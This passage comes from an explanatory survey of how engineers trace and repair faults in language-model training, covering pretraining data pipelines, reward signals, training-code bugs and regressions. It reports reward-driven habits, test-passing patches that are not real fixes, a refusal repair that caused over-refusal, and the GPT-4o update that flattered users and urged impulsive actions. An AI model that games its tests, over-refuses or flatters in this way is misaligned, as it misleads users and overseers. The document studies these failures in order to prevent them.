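Patterns like these also seem fairly repeatable. Tülu 3 comes in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, all fine-tuned on the same data. Murray and colleagues compared three learned patterns across the sizes and found them in every model, most consistently in the smallest. Later stages of training strengthened some patterns and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. The retraining experiments left out the full reinforcement learning stages, so it is uncertain how the same repairs would affect a finished model.

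### Tracing odd outputs through a pretraining pipeline

Pretraining a large model can take months, and most teams can afford only one full run. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *No Second Run* how they debugged under this restriction while training 801-30B, a 30-billion-weight model, on 11.8 trillion tokens. Six data pipelines, with more than 30 processing stages between them, turned web pages, documents and code into 1,053 subsets of training data. Even if only one subset caused a failure, finding it by repeatedly halving the list of candidates would take up to 11 training runs, each using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours.

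The team first made two pilot runs, which it stopped after one trillion and three trillion tokens. AI agents monitored the pilot models' answers to greetings and common questions and found three odd patterns:

| Prompt | Output | Cause in the data | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "deepseek" | Something like a secret access key, then the same block of settings over and over | Badly cleaned configuration files | Better cleaning of code data |
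| A request for a dinner recommendation | A multiple-choice question, "Does this sentence make sense?", and a solution to it | Many such questions in an open question-and-answer collection | Stricter filtering of machine-written data |
| The heading "New Example:" | An endless series of nearly identical division problems | A program that generated problems from prompts with too little variety | More varied prompts |

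For each pattern, the agents wrote a search program and ran it on all 1,053 subsets. People decided which matches to investigate first. The agents then followed those subsets back through the pipelines, inspected the data at each stage and proposed a repair, which a person had to approve.

This resembles how Zeller traced the stray zero in the sorting program. The data between stages is readable text, so an investigator can look for the stage where the bad pattern entered or should have been removed. The stages are also ordinary programs that engineers can rerun with little compute, without training a model. Tracing the model's output back to the data is the difficult step, but the distinctive wording made it much easier in these cases.

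Cai and colleagues re-evaluated the model to check that the repairs had worked, but they do not report how often each pattern appeared before and after. The average score on 22 benchmarks after one trillion tokens rose from 47.78 in the first pilot to 51.96 in the second and 56.83 in the main run. They acknowledge that these gains do not show the effect of any one repair, because they changed the data together with the training recipe, including the learning rate and optimiser.

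The matching text is better evidence, because a model is unlikely to answer a request for dinner ideas with that exact template unless the template appeared many times in its training data. The model could still have learned some of this behavior from similar questions in other subsets.

Pan and colleagues, by contrast, write that in pretraining, tracing specific behaviours to specific documents is "neither feasible nor necessary". The 801-30B investigation is evidence against a broad version of this claim. A model that prints something like a secret key is worth investigating, and the agents found a cause that engineers could repair. But they traced the behaviour to a type of file and a processing stage, not to a single document. Their text search also could not have found missing knowledge, which is mainly what ProDa supplies.

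### A fault in the reward

In November 2025, OpenAI noticed that its models were mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures unusually often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4. Most of it came from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy responses were 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so they were about 78 times as common per response there as elsewhere.

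The instructions explained part of the difference, but not why the habit seemed to grow from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores the model's own answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with these words.

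This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but creature words became more common without the instructions too, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had carried over to other settings. It also thinks that fine-tuning models partly on text written by models reinforced the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

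OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even without the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

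Comparing answers to the same task gives convincing evidence that the reward favoured creature words, but it doesn't show how much of the increase the reward caused. Mentions of goblins became rarer after OpenAI retired the personality, but retiring it also removed the playful instructions. Training the same model without the reward would be a stronger test, but OpenAI does not report doing so.

Examining the reward was probably more useful than looking for individual answers to blame. Deleting answers that mentioned goblins would have achieved little while the reward remained, because the model would have kept producing them. Attribution to individual answers also appears unreliable in reinforcement learning. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a known behaviour in a small model and tested methods for finding the answers that had taught it. For two of three seeds,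 ranking training steps by gradient size alone worked at least as well as the best method that took the behaviour into account. When Nautiyal controlled for fluency, the results for individual answers varied from seed to seed.

### Training a model to name its sources

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, prepare for debugging before anything goes wrong, by training a model to name the dataset behind each answer. The model sees every training example in two forms. One is the ordinary prompt and response. In the other, a special marker comes before the prompt and a tag for the dataset comes after the response. The training program minimises the combined loss

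$$L = L_{\text{standard}} + \beta \, L_{\text{debug}}$$

where the second term is the loss on the tagged form and *β* sets how much it counts. When a developer later puts the marker before a prompt, the model adds a tag to its answer. Without the marker, it answers normally.

Mo and colleagues used five datasets: questions about made-up authors, medical consultations, common misconceptions, unsafe requests, and multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. On held-out questions, an average of 95.89% of tags were correct for a Llama model and 95.68% for a Qwen model. A separate classifier with about a billion weights, trained to guess the dataset from the answer, was right more often, averaging 97.95% and 98.57%.

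The classifier's success makes the tags harder to interpret. The classifier did not use the main model's weights and presumably identified each dataset by its subject and style. The main model could produce its tags in the same way, without any information about which data its behaviour came from. Mo and colleagues counted a tag as correct if it matched the dataset that the question came from, but they did not remove that dataset and retrain to see whether the answer changed.

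This difference matters most for the failures that engineers need to debug. When Tülu 3 answers a formally worded question that isn't about code by writing code, the question resembles one dataset but the behaviour probably comes from another, so a tag based on resemblance could point to the wrong dataset.

When an answer combined facts from two sources, the DebugLM method named both for more than 99% of the questions, compared with about 95% for the classifier. However, the scoring was generous. The model answered each question ten times, and the researchers counted a success if both correct tags appeared anywhere in the ten answers, even if wrong tags appeared too. When they removed almost all randomness from the Llama model's answers, its success rate fell to 82.06%.

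Developers have to add the tags during training, so they cannot use the method on a finished model. Mo and colleagues also say it is an open question whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources. The method may also reduce general ability. The Llama model's score fell from 58.57% to 52.11% on MMLU and from 79.18% to 73.55% on ARC-Challenge, a science test, while the Qwen model lost 1.4 and 2.3 points. These figures compare the tagged models with the original ones, so the fine-tuning itself, rather than the tags, could have caused the loss.

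### How strong the evidence is

| Work | Unit | Method | Evidence of cause | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | A pattern shared by many examples | Find similar responses and count the features of their prompts | Retraining, for two patterns | Describing every example, then training new models |
| Cai and colleagues | A data subset and a processing stage | Search for the odd text, then inspect each stage | Matching text, and a new evaluation after several changes | Searching 1,053 subsets and inspecting the stages behind them |
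| OpenAI | A reward signal | Compare scores for answers to the same task | A consistent preference for creature words | Months of investigation, during which the next model began training |
| Mo and colleagues | A dataset | Train the model to produce tags | Agreement with the dataset a question came from | Tagging all the data in advance |

Retraining gives the best evidence in the table, but it is practical only when training takes fairly little compute. A team with a single pretraining run could try a smaller version of the experiment by Lee and colleagues by restarting from a saved checkpoint, training briefly with and without the suspected subset, and comparing how often the odd output appears. This would show whether the subset was sustaining the odd output at that point, but not necessarily whether the subset had started it.

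Nearly all the failures traced were habits with a recognisable wording or format, which investigators could search for or count. None of the investigations explained why a model lacked a piece of knowledge or reasoned badly about a new problem. Published cases probably make tracing look easier than it is, since a team that searches its data and finds nothing has little to publish. Murray and colleagues describe selected examples and give no overall success rate for TURF.

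### Faults in the training code

Sometimes the data is fine and the fault is in the program that trains the model. In the software analogy, this program is the compiler, which programmers rarely suspect. Training programs deserve more suspicion because they combine libraries that different teams change independently, and because new models keep introducing new types of layers.

Cai and colleagues list five problems they diagnosed in about a month. Only one, advertisements left in the training text, was a fault in the data. Another problem was in the program that feeds examples to the model, which changed the order of the examples if the team paused training and resumed it with the work divided differently among the GPUs.

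Each layer of 801-30B contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A third problem appeared in the second pilot, when a few layers sent far too many tokens to some experts, although the average across all layers looked normal. Agents searched more than 130 versions of the code and 106 settings, and traced the imbalance to a change in the penalty meant to spread tokens evenly, combined with the way the optimiser updated certain weights.

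The team then changed several settings at once. After three trillion tokens, its measure of imbalance for one layer was about 5 in the main run, compared with more than 14 in the pilot. The imbalance later rose sharply in the main run too, so the changes reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Wen and colleagues found 61 problems when they checked three training frameworks with five recently released models. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that training continued without an error message and the loss kept falling. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that trained stably to the end. For example:

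- One framework left the token that ends a reply out of the loss, so the model was not trained to stop.
- Another problem swapped the rows and columns of a weight matrix in all 32 experts while loading a model. The matrices were square, so nothing looked wrong with their size. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it still fell.
- After a pause, one optimiser lost count of how many steps it had taken. The loss then differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%.

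The missing end token could easily mislead someone debugging data. An engineer who sees a model keep writing after it has answered the question might suspect that the examples lack clear endings and add new ones that end properly. The new examples would not help, because the training program leaves their end tokens out of the loss too.

Wen and colleagues check for this problem without any training. They pass each example through the framework's data-processing code and compare the result with a reference built from the model's official format. Both the tokens and the positions that count towards the loss must match exactly. They traced 50 of the 61 problems to specific code. An engineer should run checks like these before looking for bad examples, because they take little compute and a fault in the training program could make any search of the data misleading.

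## Repairing the data without breaking what worked

When the fault is in the data, the engineer changes some examples, trains the model again and checks whether the failure has gone. Programmers who repair code also expect the rest of the program to keep working and the new behaviour to be right in cases that the tests don't cover. A change to training data may not meet either expectation.

### Right answers that turn wrong

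Suppose a repaired model gets 108 more of ProDa-16's 14,072 questions right than the old model did. The repair may have fixed 108 answers and broken none, or fixed 1,108 and broken 1,000 (these counts are invented). The average score rises by 0.77 points either way, but in the second case anyone who relied on one of those 1,000 answers now has a worse model.

A right answer that becomes wrong is a pass-to-fail change, which many researchers call a negative flip. Some report these changes as a share of all questions, others as a share of the questions the old model got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared Qwen2.5 with its successor, Qwen3, on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The average score rose by 2.1 points, but Qwen3 missed 365 of the 1,245 questions Qwen2.5 had answered correctly.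 Those 365 questions are 12.2% of all questions and 29.3% of the ones Qwen2.5 got right.

Researchers found the same pattern in earlier models. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on seven tasks. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, replaced Llama 1 with Llama 2 and fine-tuned both on the same data. The table puts their results beside those for Qwen:

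| Update | Test | Change in average score | Right answers lost, share of all questions | Share of the old model's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, new seed only | Seven language tasks | −0.5 points | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| BERT-base → BERT-large | The same seven tasks | +1.5 points | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Llama 1 → Llama 2 | HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | +0.2 points | 10.3% | 14.1% |
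| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 points | 12.2% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 points | 2.4% | 2.6% |

In the BERT results, retraining with a new seed broke 4.3% of the answers, and moving to a larger model broke only slightly more. An engineer who compared only the old and new models would blame the upgrade for losses that any retraining might have caused. The same is true of a data patch, so the baseline is retraining on the unrepaired data with new seeds.

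None of these three studies made that comparison for a small change to the data. Most of the updates in the table replaced the whole model, so the losses from a data patch are probably smaller. But at BERT's rate, changing only the seed would lose about 600 right answers on ProDa-16, far too many to check by hand after every repair.

Some of the lost answers were only lucky guesses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) corrected for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks an option at random. For example, the old and new models might each get 60% of a set of four-option questions right. Random guessing produces one right answer for every three wrong ones, so the old model's 40% of wrong answers imply that it guessed correctly on about 13.3% of the questions. If the new model gets 40% of those wrong,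 about 5.3% of all questions go from right to wrong by chance.

A more direct method is to ask each question several times. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Qwen3 was reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. Most of these changes were large, and the median change was nine answers out of ten. For two versions of Llama, testing with one answer per question missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it found were unreliable. Repeated answers reduce the effect of chance in testing but not in training, since each version came from one training run.

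### Damage that the benchmark misses

A pass-to-fail count covers only the questions in the test set. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on legal or medical data and measured many kinds of behaviour before and after. After legal training, one model with 80 billion weights had relative gains of 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on a test of following instructions, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%. Some Gemma models became much more likely to refuse requests that left out a detail.

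A repair can also do most of its damage on inputs similar to the ones it targets. *PatchBench* (2026) tested repairs that adjust a model's internal activity while it runs, without training. One such repair lowered a Llama model's MMLU score by only 0.07 points, but its score on harmless requests that resembled the repaired failure fell by 26.3 points. Data patches work differently and may do less local damage, but the result is a reason not to rely on MMLU as the main check for side effects, as Pan and colleagues did with ProDa.

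### Choosing which tests to rerun

Large programs can have thousands of tests, so programmers often rerun only those that a change could affect, a practice called regression test selection. In the postage program from earlier, only test 2 ran the line that adds a charge for delivery abroad. If a programmer edits that line, the other three tests will run the same instructions as before, so the programmer can skip them. The tool by Alonso and colleagues makes a similar selection from the source code.

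This shortcut works only when engineers know which behaviours a change can affect. In training they don't, so the only safe choice is to run the whole benchmark. Selecting questions by subject can miss side effects in other subjects. *ReCatcher* (2025) found that fine-tuning code-writing models on programming languages other than Python made them write Python with syntax errors more often, a regression of up to 12%. An engineer who had added only examples in those other languages might well have skipped the Python tests.

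Running a benchmark usually takes much less compute than training, so engineers can often run all of it. Coverage is a harder problem than compute, because no benchmark tests everything the old model did well. If engineers could predict where a model would get worse, they could write extra questions for those areas or include more of the relevant old data in training.

Developers can predict to some extent what a model will forget. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) found simple patterns connecting the examples a model learns to the old ones it forgets. Using these patterns to choose which old examples to train on again reduced forgetting, but the method relies on records from earlier fine-tuning runs.

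Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs in the models' outputs instead. Low confidence by the new model was the best sign on multiple-choice questions, but other measures often worked better on harder mathematics and code. Confidence worked well only among questions that the old model was known to have answered correctly. Without that information, its accuracy at ranking MMLU-Pro questions by risk fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

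A list of fragile questions from one model may not help with another. In Cacioli's experiment, the changes between the two Llama versions correlated at only 0.11 with those between the two Qwen versions.

### Protecting the old behaviour

One way to preserve a model's knowledge is to keep training on it. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model could produce the identification codes for 43 biological terms before fine-tuning, but could no longer produce 24 of those codes afterward. This loss was about 90% less likely for terms that were also in the fine-tuning data. Retraining the original model on the whole corrected dataset gives some of this protection, since the other fine-tuning examples are still there. But that dataset may contain little of what the model learned in pretraining.

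Replay fills that gap with older data, but it requires more training and sometimes slows learning. Most experiments in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), which used very small models, paired every batch of new data with a batch of old data, roughly doubling the data per step. *Replay on Demand* (2026) found that more replay reduced forgetting but also limited what the model learned about the new subject. Its method replays more of whatever the model is forgetting. In legal training, the model lost 4.9 points on other tasks with this method, compared with 6.7 when old text made up a fixed 10% of the data. It learned the new material equally well in both cases.

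Many companies release a model's weights without its pretraining data, so engineers have to replay similar text instead. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined such text with a penalty on changing the model, and cut forgetting to less than a seventh on average without reducing new learning. Results depend on which behaviours researchers measure. When Thede and colleagues varied the amount of general-purpose data in their training mixtures, some behaviours improved and others got worse.

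Another approach is to penalise the model during training for losing right answers. Xie and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{i \in B} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x_i)\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid x_i)\big)$$

Here *B* is the set of training examples that the old model got right and the new one currently gets wrong, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence, *D*_KL, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is 0 when they are identical. If the old model gave two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the new model gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.55.

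On average, the penalty reduced pass-to-fail changes by 31% when only the seed changed and by 36% when BERT-large replaced BERT-base. A majority vote among five new models reduced them by 56% and 21% respectively, but every answer takes five times the compute. The penalty uses the old model only during training, but it directly discourages these changes only on the training set.

Echterhoff and colleagues used a related method with newer models. Wherever the new model predicts the wrong token in training, they pull it towards the old model's prediction. In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this reduced pass-to-fail changes on HellaSwag by 41%. It also raised the average score by 6.6 points, which cut total errors by 24%, so part of the reduction came from general improvement. Imitating an old model is less useful when the old model is weak. After an update from Phi 1, which solved only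 3% of GSM8K problems, the method lowered the new model's score from 30% to 27%.

Engineers can also merge the two models after training, by averaging their weights:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

Merging needs no old data and almost no compute, but it can undo the repair. In *CFA* (2026), a model trained to navigate from images kept almost none of its new skill until the merging weight *α* reached about 0.5. Thede and colleagues found that a larger share of the new model improved performance on legal tasks but also increased forgetting. Harmon and colleagues tried merging with three models, and in two of them even a small share of the old weights worsened performance.

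Limiting how far the weights move involves a similar compromise. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), versions of a model that had moved further from the original scored worse, which favours small updates. But if a LoRA update is too small, rounding can erase most of it when engineers add it to the main weights.

### Removing, adding and rewriting examples

Different data patches also have different side effects. Removing an example makes sense if it is wrong and teaches nothing else of value. If the prompt is useful but the response is bad, rewriting the response keeps the prompt in the data. Filling a gap requires adding examples, which changes the balance of the data even when every new example is correct. For instance, training on accurate denials of false claims taught Tülu 3 to deny true ones.

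Luo and colleagues made the most direct comparison between removing training data and rewriting it, in the experiments where rewriting had the largest effect on how often models admitted ignorance. They kept the order of the training data fixed, so a reshuffle could not explain the differences. But in some models the effect of rewriting appeared early and shrank as training continued, so an engineer who tested a model halfway through training could overestimate how well the repair worked.

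They then tried the same methods on a different behaviour, refusing harmful requests, with a model of seven billion weights. The table shows some of the results, with higher scores better in every column:

| Change to the data | Harmful requests | XSTest | Harmless requests that resemble attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.516 | 0.644 |
| Delete the examples ranked most harmful | 0.784 | 0.516 | 0.664 |
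| Rewrite random examples as refusals | 0.795 | 0.504 | 0.684 |
| Rewrite the examples ranked most helpful as refusals | 0.880 | 0.252 | 0.764 |

XSTest checks for excessive refusal, so the fall to 0.252 suggests that the strongest repair also made the model refuse many harmless requests. The last column suggests the opposite, and an engineer who had used only that test would have thought the repair had no such side effect.

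Luo and colleagues did not test adding new examples. Nobody appears to have published a fair comparison of all three repairs, which would apply each one to the same failures, change the same number of examples each time and repeat the training with several seeds.

### Repairs that only satisfy the tests

Software engineers have already tried automated repair with tests as the only check. GenProg, a repair tool from around 2010, copied, deleted and swapped lines of code until the faulty program passed its tests. Its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs. In 2015, Zichao Qi and colleagues examined the patches and found that only 18 of the bugs had a patch that gave the right output on the tests, and only two had a patch that was correct.

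Some of the original checks tested only whether the program ended without an error, so a patch could pass by making the program stop immediately. Many other patches removed a feature. Qi and colleagues then built a tool that could only remove features, and it found at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

In the same year, Edward Smith and colleagues ran two repair tools on small student programs, using one set of tests to guide the repairs and another to judge them. The repaired programs usually passed no more of the second set than the originals had. If a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. The students' own repairs also tended to fit the tests too closely.

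Language models now repair much harder bugs, but they still write incomplete patches that look right. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes a fault in Astropy, an astronomy library, that affected saving and reloading tables. Claude repaired the saving code, which now added extra header rows, but didn't change the loading code, so the program crashed when it tried to read the new headers as numbers.

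A test can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. In *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), a test called `leftInputUnclosed` led a language model to change the line that closes the input, though that line was not the cause of the bug. ProDa's diagnosing model could make a similar mistake, since it receives the failed question but not the training data.

A model that does well on new questions may still lose that skill when it is trained further. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) trained a Qwen model repeatedly on the same solutions to mathematics problems. The model scored 96.0% on a test after about one pass through the solutions and 96.3% after about three. After 20 more training steps on different material, the one-pass version still scored 96.0%, but the three-pass version fell to 79.6%. An engineer who repairs a model through successive rounds of training could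 therefore damage a skill that had just passed its tests.

### Choosing held-out questions

Smith and colleagues' design also suits data patches. The engineer uses one set of questions to diagnose failures and write repairs, then scores the model on a different set. ProDa instead scores the model on the same questions it based its repairs on.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tested a program that revised a model's instructions to raise its score on a tuning set. The gains did not always carry over to separate questions. On competition mathematics, the tuning score rose from 62.5% to 68.8%, but the score on the separate questions fell from 53.3% to 50.0%, as three wrong answers became right and four right answers became wrong. On a privacy benchmark, the tuning score rose by 23.3 points and the separate score by 26.3, with ten wrong answers corrected and no right answers lost. These tests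 were small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

A good held-out question is absent from the training data and tests the same knowledge or skill as the failed question. It should differ from the failed question in whatever the model could have memorised instead, including the wording, numbers and source passage. Some held-out questions should also use a different answer format. Questions from the same passage should all go in either the training set or the held-out set.

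For the Fresnel question that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong by choosing all four options, an engineer might use these tests:

| Type of question | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Failed question | The original question about Fresnel's method | Check that the known failure has gone |
| Held-out question | An open question asking whether a bright band is dimmer with five strips or seven | Check that the model understands the method |
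| Nearby question | A diffraction question in which all four options are correct | Check that the model hasn't just learned to choose fewer options |
| Unrelated question | A question about trade law | Look for damage elsewhere |

A question counts as held-out only until its result influences a repair. After that it belongs with the diagnostic questions, so every further round of debugging needs some new held-out questions.

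### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on April 28.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

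OpenAI had tested the combined update before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The trial was also a poor independent check, because it measured users' approval, which the new reward had trained the model to seek, so a flattering model could do well on both the reward and the trial.

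OpenAI later said that it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, much as it does other safety risks. That would help with sycophancy now that testers know to look for it, but it wouldn't identify which changes had combined badly. Three changes can be combined in eight ways, counting the version with none of them, so a full comparison would require training eight models for each seed. OpenAI's account does not include such a comparison.
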